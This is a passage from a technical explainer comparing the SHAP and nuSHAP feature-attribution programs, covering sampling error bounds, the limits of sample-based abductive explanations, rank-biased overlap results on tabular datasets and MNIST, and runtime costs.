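Each score therefore has at least a 98.5% chance of being within 0.0015 of its target. Because a feature's gain is either 0 or 1, the range in Hoeffding's inequality is r = 1, and the required number of orders is

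ln(2/0.015) / (2 · 0.0015²) ≈ 1.09 million

Castro and colleagues' own rule relies on a normal approximation and would require at most about 657,000.

The guarantee is weak for images. Each MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and their corrected scores add up to 1, so the average score is 0.0013, which is smaller than the tolerance. The guarantee also allows a 1.5% failure probability per pixel, so about 12 pixels per image could fall outside the tolerance on average. The actual errors are probably much smaller than the guarantee allows, because estimates of small scores vary little. Over 1.09 million orders, an estimate of 0.0013 has a standard error of about 0.00003.

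A more serious limit is that nuSHAP checks only a finite sample of inputs, because proving that a set of pixels forces a neural network's decision takes too long to do millions of times. It treats a set as forcing the decision if no input in the sample matches the instance on that set but has a different prediction.

Marques-Silva gives an example with four features and seven inputs. The instance is (1, 1, 1, 1), with class 1. Four of the inputs have class 0:

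| Input with class 0 | Features that differ from the instance |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 4 |

A set of features forces the prediction within the sample if it includes at least one feature from every row, so the abductive explanations are {1} and {2, 4}. This check needs no solver and works for any model because it uses only recorded inputs and outputs.

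However, the sample contains only three of the eight possible inputs with x1 = 1. If the model assigns class 0 to (1, 0, 1, 1), feature 1 doesn't force the prediction. The guarantees that a zero score means "irrelevant" and a nonzero score means "relevant" then also apply only to the sample.

How much this matters depends on how completely the sample covers the possible inputs. For the mux6 dataset, which has six yes-or-no features, nuSHAP's samples contained an average of 63.9 of the 64 possible inputs, so its scores describe nearly the whole model. For MNIST, they contained about 2,930 inputs. If each of those inputs had an even, independent chance of matching the instance at each pixel, the chance that any of them matched on 20 chosen pixels would be below 0.3%, so almost any 20 pixels would appear to force the prediction. Real pixels aren't independent, but a small sample can still make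 many arbitrary sets of pixels look sufficient. More random orders don't help, because they only bring the estimate closer to the corrected score for that sample.

### Do SHAP and nuSHAP agree?

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two programs on ten tabular datasets, with 50 instances each, and on 20 MNIST images. They measured how similar the top five features were by rank-biased overlap:

overlap = Σ for d = 1 to 5 of 0.5ᵈ · (number of features in both top-d lists) / d

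The first place has by far the most weight. Because the sum stops at five places, identical orders reach only 0.97, or 0.94 for the iris dataset, which has four features. The last column of the table gives the average overlap that a random order would have:

| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap, SHAP sorted by score | Mean overlap, SHAP sorted by absolute score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
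| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| connect-4 | Nearest neighbors | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbors | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbors | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 168 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
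| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.002 |

The two programs agree well on the small decision trees for iris and mux6 but often disagree elsewhere, and their top five features usually differ when there are dozens to choose from. Their mean overlap is above chance on all ten tabular datasets, although only slightly on coil2000, and is close to the maximum on iris. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the programs' results, which is accurate for MNIST, where the highest overlap for any image was 0.06, but not for iris or mux6.

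Ties may account for part of the disagreement. Swapping the first two features in one of two identical orders lowers the overlap from 0.97 to 0.47. The refused applicant's customer status and record have equal corrected scores, so a program has to put one of them first arbitrarily. The overlap might therefore fall by half even if both sets of scores were exact.

Létoffé and colleagues ran SHAP's exact explainer on adult, corral, iris and mux6. It evaluates every coalition instead of sampling, so its scores have no coalition-sampling error for the background data used. The low overlap of 0.37 on adult must therefore come mainly from the difference between the two games, apart from ties and nuSHAP's small errors. On the other seven datasets, SHAP sampled coalitions, so estimation error may have added to the disagreement, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

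Marques-Silva presents the same figures and comments that SHAP "produces results of very poor quality". The figures would support this only if everyone agreed that the corrected scores were the right target. Measuring the quality of SHAP's estimates requires comparing them with exact scores for SHAP's own game, as Huang and Marques-Silva tried to do with their six decision trees.

### The price of a stronger check

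On average, nuSHAP took 48.9 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 281.3 for SHAP, and 1.7 seconds on coil2000, compared with 28.2. SHAP was faster on five of the smaller problems, taking under a second while nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 2.9. But nuSHAP used inputs that SHAP had already generated, which Létoffé and colleagues recorded to make the comparison fair. If nuSHAP's times exclude the model calls for those inputs, running it alone would take longer.

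Replacing the sample with a network verifier would extend the guarantee to every input within ε of the image. A forcing set remains forcing when features are added, so a binary search could find the decisive pixel in each order of 784 pixels with about ten checks. For 1.09 million orders, that is about 11 million verifier calls per image, which would take about four months at one second per call with no timeouts.
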